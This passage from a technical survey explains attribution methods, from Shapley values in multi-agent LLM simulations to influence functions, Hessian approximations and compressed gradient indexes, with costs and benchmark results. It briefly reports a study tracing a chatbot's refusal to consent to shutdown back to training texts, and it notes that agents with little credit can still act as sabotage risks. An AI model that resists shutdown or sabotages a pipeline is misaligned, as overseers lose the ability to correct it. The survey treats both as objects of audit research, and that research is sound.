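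SLIC can also miss redundancy between agents, which is what makes leave-one-out fail. In one case, two agents identified a skin infection as leishmaniasis. The rubric required it to be named as a possibility, but one agent had stated it as a definite diagnosis, so SLIC assigned all the credit to the other.

For more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues had no exact values to compare SLIC's with, so they inserted false statements into one agent's work at a time and measured how far the final score dropped. Across four kinds of task, the average rank correlation between these drops and SLIC's values was 0.868 for moderate or severe errors and 0.612 for slight ones. Some agents with little credit could still ruin the result because they controlled a step that everything else passed through. Low credit therefore does not rule out an agent as a sabotage risk.

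### Sampling when there are hundreds of actions

An evaluator may want to know which action caused a problem, as well as which agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) study extreme events, such as bursts of volatility, in simulated economies, stock markets and social networks. They treat every action by every agent as a separate contributor. Ten agents over about 34 time steps take about 340 actions, which can be combined into far too many sets to evaluate.

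Tang and colleagues therefore sample random orders of the actions. They begin with a version of events in which a harmless action, such as holding a portfolio unchanged, replaces every real one. They restore the real actions one at a time in the sampled order, simulate the outcome after each, and credit the action with the change in risk. Its score is the average over M orders. The total cost is

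M × (number of actions) × (cost of one simulation),

which grows in proportion to the number of actions instead of doubling with each one. With M = 1,000, an economy with 340 actions needs about 340,000 simulations. An agent's total score is the sum of its actions' scores, and the same scores can show when the risk arose.

Running this many simulations is feasible because the language models don't have to run again. Each action is either replayed from the record or replaced with the harmless substitute, and only the rules of the simulated world are applied anew. As a result, no agent can react to the change. If one trader had not sold, the others might have traded differently, and the scores don't account for this. Ablation as Lu and colleagues perform it includes such reactions, but it requires running the models each time.

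To check the sampling, Tang and colleagues computed exact values for four agents over five steps, which gives 20 actions and about a million sets of actions. With 1,000 sampled orders, the average cosine similarity between sampled and exact scores was above 0.99 for all five language models they tried. With ten, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. They did not have exact values for the longer simulations.

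In the longer simulations, the ten highest-scoring actions were replaced with harmless ones to measure the fall in risk. Risk fell by 45% in the economy run by GPT-4o mini, compared with 8% when ten random actions were replaced. In the stock market run by the same model, it fell by 60%, compared with 1%. The results were less clear in an economy run by Qwen-Plus, where replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised risk by 32% and replacing three random ones raised it by 86%. As with training data, Shapley values do not have to match the effect of a deletion.

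### Gradients for very large populations

Sampling is still slow for a simulated society with a million members. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses gradients instead. The method describes each agent i by a few numbers zᵢ, such as its followers, posts and replies received, and expresses the outcome as a formula f of everyone's numbers. The agent's score is its *Aumann–Shapley value*,

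φᵢ = Σ_d (z_{i,d} − z⁰_d) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_{i,d} ( z⁰ + τ(z − z⁰) ) dτ,

where d runs over the agent's numbers and z⁰ is a baseline, normally zero. As τ goes from 0 to 1, all agents move together from the baseline to their actual values. The integral averages the effect of a small change in one agent's numbers along the way.

The three identical answers show why the average is necessary. Let zᵢ be 1 if agent i takes part and 0 if it does not, and write the team's score as

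f = 14 [ 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃) ],

which equals 14 as soon as one agent takes part. When all three are present to the degree τ, the gradient for any one of them is 14(1 − τ)². At τ = 1 this is zero, like the leave-one-out effect. Its average between τ = 0 and τ = 1 is 14/3, the Shapley value. The two kinds of value agree exactly here because f is linear in each agent's participation when the others are fixed. For other formulas they can differ.

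A single backward pass through f gives the gradients for all agents at once, so the method does not need to form sets of agents. It approximates the integral with about 30 passes, whether there are ten agents or a million, and each pass takes time proportional to the number of agents. Some formulas have an exact solution that needs no passes. With one such formula, scoring a million users took 9 milliseconds on an Apple M4 processor, while sampled Shapley values with 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes. Leave-one-out scales just as well on the same formula, so much of the speed comes from using a formula instead of a simulation.

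The formula f must be differentiable with respect to the agents' numbers, and the paper's theory assumes that it is twice differentiable. If f contains a maximum or a threshold, a researcher has to substitute a smooth approximation, and conclusions about the approximation may not hold for the original. The agents can be anything, including language models accessible only through their text. The formula also doesn't account for how agents react to each other. If one person's post prompts a thousand others to write, each of those posts counts towards the score of the person who wrote it. A high score means that an agent accounts for a large share of f, but does not necessarily mean that the outcome would have been different without that agent.

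The largest test covered 1,671,587 real users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026. The tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the total on a measure of how much attention a technology topic received. When the calculation was repeated on 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, a plausible way to choose participants for a small simulation, users from the same top tenth accounted for 48%.

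Much of the disagreement comes from which users were chosen. Random samples of 100 did not exaggerate the role of popular accounts in this way, though they understated the share of the top 1%, giving 0.8% instead of the 3.7% found in the full population. If f is an average of separate terms, one for each agent, multiplying every agent's share in the sample by the same factor gives its share in the population. The paper proves that this guarantee fails for some formulas in which agents' contributions interact, such as the variance. On the Bluesky data, the best single factor left a relative error of 0.10 to 0.98 for the three formulas of this kind, but the order of the sampled users hardly changed. A small simulation may therefore rank its own agents correctly and still misestimate how much a whole class of agents contributes.

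Tests on simulated agents were much smaller. The Kendall correlation between the gradient method's rankings and sampled Shapley values was 0.80 in an economy of 10 agents and 0.96 in a social network of 20. The largest simulation had 1,000 agents, but language models supplied only the initial personas and messages, and fixed rules determined everything else.

None of these four papers uses the agents' internal activations to assign credit. Jiang and colleagues work from the transcript because the internals of language models are hard to inspect, and Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through a commercial interface that does not expose them.

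## Influence functions and the cost of curvature

An evaluator who has a model's parameters can use an influence function to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. The estimate uses the gradients and curvature of the finished model. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Computing the curvature was the main obstacle for years, but better approximations have made it manageable. For large models, most of the computation now goes into the gradients of the training data.

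### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training has reached the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; θ).

Now give one example, z_m, a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z_m; θ). Write θ(ε) for the new minimum. The gradient is zero there:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m; θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

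H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z_m; θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θ*),

where H is the Hessian of J. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes at the rate −∇L(q; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θ*). Each example has a weight of 1/N to begin with, so removing z_m means setting ε = −1/N. The estimated leave-one-out effect is

Δ_m(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m; θ*).

The training gradient, on the right, is the pull of z_m on the parameters. Removing that pull leaves an imbalance, which the inverse Hessian converts into a movement of the parameters. The parameters move a short way in directions where the loss rises steeply and a long way where it is nearly flat. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the same pull moves the parameters 10,000 times as far in the flat direction. The query gradient then converts the movement into a change in the query's loss.

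A model with one parameter, θ, shows the arithmetic. If θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)², the best θ is their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so dθ/dε is 3. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/4, which gives an estimated shift of −0.75. The actual shift is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The estimated change, −0.75, differs from the exact change, −1, because the estimate extends a straight line from ε = 0, while the exact minimum, θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), follows a curve. Removing the 6 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which the estimate leaves unchanged. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining ¾ gives −1. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

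The chain rule adds a second error because it ignores how the query's gradient changes as θ moves. If the query is the number 10, removing the 6 raises the query's loss from 24.5 to 32, an effect of 7.5. The formula gives ¼ × (−7) × 1 × (−3) = 5.25, which has the right sign but is too small.

### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Some eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature of the loss along H's main directions, may then be zero or negative. H has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero, and a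 negative eigenvalue reverses the predicted movement along its direction.

Most implementations therefore replace H with G + λI. The *Gauss–Newton matrix* G comes from treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, which leaves only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues. The *damping* term λI adds a small positive number λ to each eigenvalue, so the inverse always exists.

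These repairs did not make the estimates match retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the two for neural networks in 2020 and called influence estimates "fragile" and "erroneous". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, whereas the derivation starts from the finished ones.
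- Damping keeps the parameters near their final values, which retraining does not.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the model even with no example missing.
- The estimate extends a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse.

The starting point, the damping and the early stopping caused most of the mismatch in every kind of neural network they tested, from small regression models to a two-layer language model. Straight-line extrapolation and the approximate inverse added much less. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question from the one people usually have in mind. They define the answer as the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), the parameters that minimise

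(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z_m; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here θˢ is the final parameters, whether or not training reached a minimum. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the predictions on example i differ from the finished model's, and the last term penalises movement of the parameters. With ε = −1/N, the formula describes how the finished model would change if it lost the contribution of z_m but kept its other predictions nearly the same. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact influence for this objective.

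Bae and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by removing 20 random examples one at a time. For a small fully connected network, the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with the effects of retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Some of the disagreement with retraining may be noise, as in the concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

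The PBRF suits an audit of one particular model, because it describes that model and not others trained from different seeds. It is less reliable for a developer who wants to delete data and retrain, especially if the deletion is large, since Bae and colleagues found that the extrapolation error rises sharply with the share removed. It also describes only small changes around the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training.

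### Why nobody inverts the Hessian directly

GPT-2 small contains 24 weight matrices of size 3,072 × 768, each with about 2.36 million weights. The block of the curvature matrix for one of them has 2.36 million squared, or about 5.6 trillion, entries. Storing that block would take 11 terabytes at two bytes per entry, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁹ operations.

The influence formula needs only the product of the inverse with a vector, however, and software can multiply G by a vector without forming G, for about the cost of a gradient. The order of the multiplications also matters. An evaluator can first compute

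v = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(q; θˢ)

for the query, and then take the dot product of v with each training gradient. This requires one difficult calculation per query instead of one per training example.

Koh and Liang computed v with an algorithm called *LiSSA*. Let g be the query gradient. LiSSA starts from r₀ = g and repeats

rⱼ = g + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data and α is a step size. After enough steps, αrⱼ is close to v. The recursion is a matrix version of the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. If a is 0.5, seven terms come within 1% of the answer, but if a is 0.001, it takes about 4,600. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions, which behave like the small a, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps per query.

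Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping LiSSA early, after J steps, is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which mostly suppresses the flat directions. In tests on two image datasets, leaving out those directions lowered the LDS, so an accurate method has to include them.

*Conjugate gradients*, a standard algorithm for solving large systems of equations, works poorly with the noise from small batches, so each step has to go through the whole training set. *Arnoldi iteration* finds the directions of greatest curvature once and inverts the matrix only within them, so each query takes less computation. Schioppa and colleagues applied it to image models with 300 million parameters in 2022. But it discards the flat directions that Wang and colleagues found to be important.

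### K-FAC and EK-FAC

*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC) makes the matrix smaller by using the structure of a layer. For a single token, the gradient of each weight is the product of two numbers, the input to that weight and the gradient at the output it feeds into. K-FAC records how the layer's inputs vary together in one matrix, A, and how its output gradients vary together in another, S. It then approximates the layer's curvature as

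G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S,

where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. For the 3,072 × 768 layer, the two factors have 3,072² + 768² entries, about 10 million instead of 5.6 trillion. Inverting them takes about 30 billion operations, and this has to happen only once per model. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, the result is simply S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

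K-FAC assumes that different layers do not interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. It also sets the curvature along each main direction to the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. This takes another pass over the data and adds 2.36 million numbers for the example layer. In a language model, the measurement also captures some of the correlation between tokens in the same text, which the factors leave out.

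*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) measures how much error each simplification of the Hessian adds. In three sets of experiments, factorising the layers' curvature accounted for 85% to 92% of the total error between the full Hessian and K-FAC. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix and treating layers as independent accounted for the rest. EK-FAC had a higher LDS than K-FAC throughout, though a lower one than unfactorised layers.

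Researchers disagree about whether EK-FAC's correction is worth another pass. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found that the correction clearly improved attribution for image generators. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit on GPT-2 models and used plain K-FAC. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, which may have left less for the correction to improve.

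Treating layers as independent can be a poor assumption for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, because its query and key weight matrices work only as a pair. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore fits EK-FAC to the two matrices joined together. Many researchers leave out attention and use only the *MLP layers*, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still applies EK-FAC only to these layers.

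*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests that shortcut on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut the time for comparing examples by about a quarter. Fitting EK-FAC took over an hour either way, even for such a small model. Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC to compare examples.

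### DataInf and ASTRA

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, developed a method for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA), like the career-advice model. They approximate the curvature of a layer as the average of ggᵀ over the training gradients g. Inverting that average is hard, but each term has a simple inverse once damping is added:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg)).

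DataInf averages the inverses of the curvature matrices for individual training examples instead of inverting the average matrix, which reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients. For a layer with D parameters and N training examples, the exact method needs on the order of D³ operations for the inverse alone, while DataInf needs on the order of N × D in total.

The swap can be inaccurate. Take λ = 1 and two one-parameter gradients whose squares are 0 and 4. The correct value is 1/(2 + 1), or about 0.33, but DataInf averages 1 and 1/5 to get 0.6. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits adapters, which have few parameters. A rank-4 adapter for the 3,072 × 768 layer has 15,360. On RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for exact influence calculations, DataInf matched the exact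 values better than LiSSA did, though they ran LiSSA for only ten steps. DataInf's accuracy generally fell as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 4.

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Amiri, 2025) compares methods for finding deliberately mislabelled examples in four language datasets. With rank-2 adapters, DataInf scored between 0.72 and 0.93, LiSSA between 0.50 and 0.67, and a plain comparison of gradients between 0.64 and 0.81. On one dataset, DataInf scored 0.93 while the original influence calculation scored 0.80. An approximation can therefore do well at finding mislabelled data without closely matching the influence function.

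EK-FAC and DataInf have no simple setting that trades more computation for a better answer. *ASTRA*, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds one to EK-FAC. It repeats

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − α (P + λ̃I)⁻¹ [ (G̃ + λI) vₖ − g ],

where P is the EK-FAC approximation, λ̃ is its damping and g is again the query gradient. The square bracket measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation, and EK-FAC converts that error into a correction. Starting from zero with α = 1 and equal damping, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps remove the errors caused by EK-FAC's assumptions. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

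ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting that Wang and colleagues tried. The LDS reached around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged scores from several trained models. The largest gain was on an image classifier with convolutional layers, where averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. These results show that influence functions can predict the effects of retraining fairly well, despite the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found for single removals. The largest language model in the tests was GPT-2, and checking its scores required 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

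The table compares the methods on the 3,072 × 768 layer. The methods need training gradients to score examples, but the table includes these gradients only for DataInf, which also uses them to approximate the curvature.

| Method | Numbers held in memory | Preparation | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 5.6 trillion | About 10¹⁹ operations | One very large matrix product |
| LiSSA | 2.4 million per vector | None | Up to thousands of steps |
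| Arnoldi | 2.4 million per direction | Finding the main directions | One projection |
| K-FAC | 10 million | One pass over the data | Two matrix products |
| EK-FAC | 12.4 million | Two passes over the data | A few matrix products |
| DataInf, rank-4 adapter | 15,360 per vector | Training gradients | Dot products with all training gradients |
| ASTRA | 12.4 million, plus 2.4 million per vector | Same as EK-FAC | Up to a few hundred steps |

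Whether ASTRA's extra steps matter depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 100 examples, 200 steps process 20,000 examples per query. That is more than three times the size of the career-advice dataset, but very little compared with a search through millions of pretraining texts.

### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. They studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC on the MLP layers only. On the smallest model and several much smaller networks, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than comparing gradients without any curvature. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

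The most influential training texts changed with model size. When the query was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down, the top texts for the 810-million-parameter model shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert. In larger models, English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the query.

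In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no single text had an influence above 1, the level at which adding another copy would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7, and few exceeded 0.1. An evaluator who tried to remove one of these behaviours by deleting a few documents would probably fail, because the influence was spread across more than a handful of texts.

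Two other findings affect how far an evaluator can trust a ranking. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing the order reduced its influence almost to zero. Influence was also spread about equally, on average, across the lower, middle and upper layers, so a method that saves computation by using only the last layer would miss much of it.

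Grosse and colleagues took answers from a fine-tuned assistant and traced them using smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their results therefore show which texts made such answers possible before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave them.

With EK-FAC in place, computing the gradients of the training data became the bottleneck. Grosse and colleagues estimated that doing this for an entire pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars for models of that time. One way to reduce the work was to select 10,000 candidate texts for each query with *TF-IDF*, a standard search method that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with the query. This can exclude texts related to the query only in meaning, which were often the most influential for the largest model.

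The alternative was *query batching*, which handles a fixed set of queries in a single pass over the data and is also available in the Bergson library. It requires holding the vectors v for all the queries in memory, so Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's part of v with a matrix of rank 32. For a 3,072 × 768 layer, this takes about 123,000 numbers instead of 2.36 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once. The approximation hardly changed the scores. Low-rank compression worked less well for the image generators that Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied, so they stored each number with less precision instead.

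Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, searching about 5 million unfiltered texts would find as many highly influential ones as the TF-IDF filter did. If 500 queries share that search, it requires 10,000 gradients per query, the same number as filtering, and avoids the filter's bias towards texts that share words with the query. They searched at least 10 million texts, still only a fraction of the corpus.

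A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the software could save it and reuse it for the next batch of queries. But at two bytes per parameter, one full gradient of the 52-billion-parameter model takes 104 gigabytes, and 10 million of them would take about a million terabytes. Grosse and colleagues found that reading gradients from disk would be slower than computing them again, so every new batch requires another pass over the training texts. Even on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues measured a query time of about 20 hours for EK-FAC.

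## Storing compressed gradients for repeated queries

A *gradient index* stores compressed training gradients so that an evaluator does not have to recompute them for every batch of queries. To build the index, the software runs each training example through the model once and compresses its gradient. It then compresses each query's gradient in the same way and compares it with the stored ones.

Write φ(z) for the compressed gradient of example z, a list of D numbers, and Φ for the N × D table of all the stored gradients. Most gradient indexes compute a score of the form

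s(q, zᵢ) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ).

This is the influence function with compressed gradients in place of full ones and the D × D matrix ΦᵀΦ approximating the curvature. If D is small enough, the software can invert this matrix directly instead of relying on EK-FAC's assumptions. It does this once per model, usually layer by layer. Each query then needs one multiplication by the inverse and N dot products.

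### Random projection in TRAK

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, compresses a gradient of p numbers to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that such a projection approximately preserves dot products. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is 1/√k of the product of their lengths, or 1.6% at k = 4,096 and 0.4% at k = 65,536. This error hardly matters for a near-copy of the query. But most training texts have gradients almost perpendicular to the query's, and the error can easily change their ranking.

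Park and colleagues derive the score by treating the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients, and statisticians have had a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since 1981. After dropping two terms that made little difference, the score is

τᵢ(q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

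where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for training example i. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore gets little credit. TRAK averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets, to reduce the effect of the random seed, and then sets the smallest scores to zero. Several checkpoints from one training run can replace the separate models without much loss of accuracy.

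The projection itself becomes the obstacle for large models. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that compressing the gradient of a model with eight billion parameters (p) to about 4,000 numbers (k) would require a random matrix of 128 terabytes. Multiplying by that matrix also takes on the order of k × p operations, compared with t × p for the backward pass through a text of t tokens. For a text of 512 tokens, projecting the gradient would therefore take about eight times as much computation as producing it. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

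### Projecting both sides of a layer

Choe and colleagues solve this with *LoGra*, which uses the same structure as K-FAC. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix W is a sum over tokens,

∇W = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ,

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and δₜ is the gradient at its output. LoGra compresses the two vectors separately, with small random matrices P_in and P_out, before multiplying them:

φ = Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in xₜ)ᵀ = P_out ∇W P_inᵀ.

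The software never has to form the full gradient. For a 3,072 × 768 layer of GPT-2 small, shrinking each side of the gradient by a factor of 8, to 384 × 96, leaves 36,864 numbers. A single projection matrix for this layer would have 87 billion entries, whereas P_in and P_out together have 1.25 million. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the two-sided matrices take about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes.

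Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU. EK-FAC scored 12.2 pairs of query and training text per second, so 256 queries would have taken 11,300 GPU-hours. LoGra scored 79,004 pairs per second, so the same job would take under two hours. LoGra's index took up 3.5 terabytes, and building it at the reported 4,696 tokens per second would take about 59 hours. At the prices they cite, $4 an hour for the GPU and $0.03 an hour per terabyte of storage, EK-FAC would cost about $45,000 for the 256 queries. LoGra's index would cost about $240 to build and $2.50 a day to store.

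The 6,500-fold speedup depends on handling 256 queries together. With four queries at a time, LoGra scored 1,600 pairs per second, only about 130 times as many as EK-FAC, because it loads the same gradients from disk regardless of the number of queries.

In retraining tests on two image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than comparing gradients without curvature. Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with ones that keep the directions of greatest curvature, reasoning that damping suppresses the flat directions anyway. This helped on images but not on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for the larger language models. Leaving out the flat directions may reduce accuracy, since it lowered the LDS in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ASTRA.

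### TrackStar

Texts with unusually large gradients tend to come first for many unrelated queries. *TrackStar*, which Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data, corrects for this and for two other sources of noise. It computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P ( ∇L(z) / √V ), and then φ(z) = G(z) / ‖G(z)‖.

V is the optimiser's running estimate of each parameter's squared gradient, and dividing by √V stops a few parameters from dominating. P is a two-sided random projection to 65,536 numbers. R is used in place of the curvature, and is a weighted average of two matrices, one built from training gradients and the other from query gradients. The query matrix suppresses what all the queries have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country". The last step scales every vector to length 1.

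Chang and colleagues tested these corrections on their eight-billion-parameter model by searching all the Wikipedia sentences for given facts. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.064 without any correction, 0.266 after scaling the gradients to length 1, and 0.365 with the full method. The tail-patch score for the same three versions rose from 0.35% to 0.65% to 0.90%. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each query came with only 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 in the full search, so a good result on a few hundred candidates is weak evidence that a method can search millions.

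The compressed gradients for the whole pretraining corpus took up 87 terabytes, with 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. Longer vectors would probably have given better results for this model, since its scores were still rising with vector length, but Chang and colleagues had reached their memory limit. The scores of their two smaller models, with 154 million and one billion parameters, had begun to level off.

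Because TrackStar applies R^(−1/2) to both the query and the training example, its final score is an ordinary dot product. Standard nearest-neighbour software can therefore search the index without comparing the query with every entry, though it may miss some of the best matches. The Bergson library of Quirke and colleagues offers both approximate and exact search.

### Sparse projection and rank-one storage

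*GraSS*, which Hu and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the computation needed to compress each gradient. Its version for linear layers keeps only some entries of the layer's inputs and output gradients and multiplies these to form a small gradient matrix. It then compresses the matrix further with a sparse random projection, which avoids most of the multiplications because each entry contributes to only a few of the final numbers. The result is still a vector of D numbers, so it takes as much space to store and as long to read as any other vector of that length.

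LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, reduces the storage instead. The sum for GPT-2 small shows why this matters. Its linear layers have 84.9 million weights. Shrinking both sides of every layer by a factor f divides the number of stored values by f², so at f = 8 each example needs

84.9 million / 64 ≈ 1.33 million numbers.

At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients for 232,585 training examples take 575 GiB (617 billion bytes). The training text itself is only 119 million tokens. At f = 4, the index would be more accurate but take about 2,300 GiB.

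LoRIF approximates each layer's compressed gradient, a matrix with d₂ rows and d₁ columns, by the product of two vectors:

φ ≈ u vᵀ.

LoRIF approximates each layer's compressed gradient as the product of two vectors, so it stores d₁ + d₂ numbers instead of d₁ × d₂. For the 3,072 × 768 layer at f = 4, that is 768 + 192 = 960 instead of 147,456. Over all layers, each example needs 36,864 numbers, and the whole index should take about 16 GiB, close to the 16.6 GiB that Li and colleagues measured. If one pair of vectors is not accurate enough, LoRIF can use the sum of c such products, which takes c times the space.

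The approximation is rough. In GPT-2 small and OLMo-3-7B, a single product captured only 30% to 39% of the squared size of the compressed gradients. In Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, it captured 55% to 74%. Li and colleagues still found that, when disk space is limited, it is best to start from a larger compressed gradient and store a rough approximation of it. At 16.6 GiB, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.207 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.097 for GraSS's method for linear layers. Adding GraSS's masks to LoRIF made the compression steps 1.39 times faster with almost no change in LDS at 16.6 GiB, but lowered the LDS at 4.1 GiB.

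### A smaller curvature matrix

Larger compressed gradients make the curvature matrix too big. At D = 147,456, one layer's matrix has 21.7 billion entries and takes 87 gigabytes at four bytes each. LoRIF therefore uses a *truncated singular value decomposition* (SVD), which finds the r directions along which the stored gradients are largest:

Φ ≈ U Σ Vᵀ.

V has r columns, one for each direction, and the diagonal matrix Σ gives the size of the gradients along them. The curvature is then approximately VΣ²Vᵀ + λI. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives

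(VΣ²Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) I − (1/λ²) V (Σ⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹ Vᵀ.

The matrix inside the brackets on the right is diagonal, so inverting it takes only r divisions. For a single direction with Σ² = 99 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 1/(1/99 + 1) = 0.01, which matches the direct calculation, 1/(99 + 1). In every direction that V leaves out, the formula uses only the damping.

Multiplying by the query and training gradients gives the LoRIF score:

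s(q, zᵢ) = (1/λ) φ(q)ᵀφ(zᵢ) − (1/λ²) (Vᵀφ(q))ᵀ (Σ⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹ (Vᵀφ(zᵢ)).

The first term compares the gradients directly, and the second subtracts most of the agreement along directions that many training examples share. With rank-one storage, the dot product in the first term is (u_q · uᵢ)(v_q · vᵢ) for each layer. At r = 4,096, the software holds 604 million numbers for the example layer instead of 21.7 billion.

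Li and colleagues timed both steps on GPT-2 small at f = 8. LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Rank-one storage cut the total to 11 seconds, and the truncated SVD cut it to 7.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and colleagues used the 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens as training data and 487 held-out sequences as queries. They ran the methods on one H200 GPU with a fast solid-state drive. The query times below are for all 487 queries together, and the LDS values have margins of error of about 0.01.

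| Method | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, f = 4, c = 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, f = 8 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar, f = 8 | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| LoGra, f = 16 | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, f = 4, c = 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, f = 16, c = 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| LoGra, f = 32 | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
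| Gradient dot product, f = 8 | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

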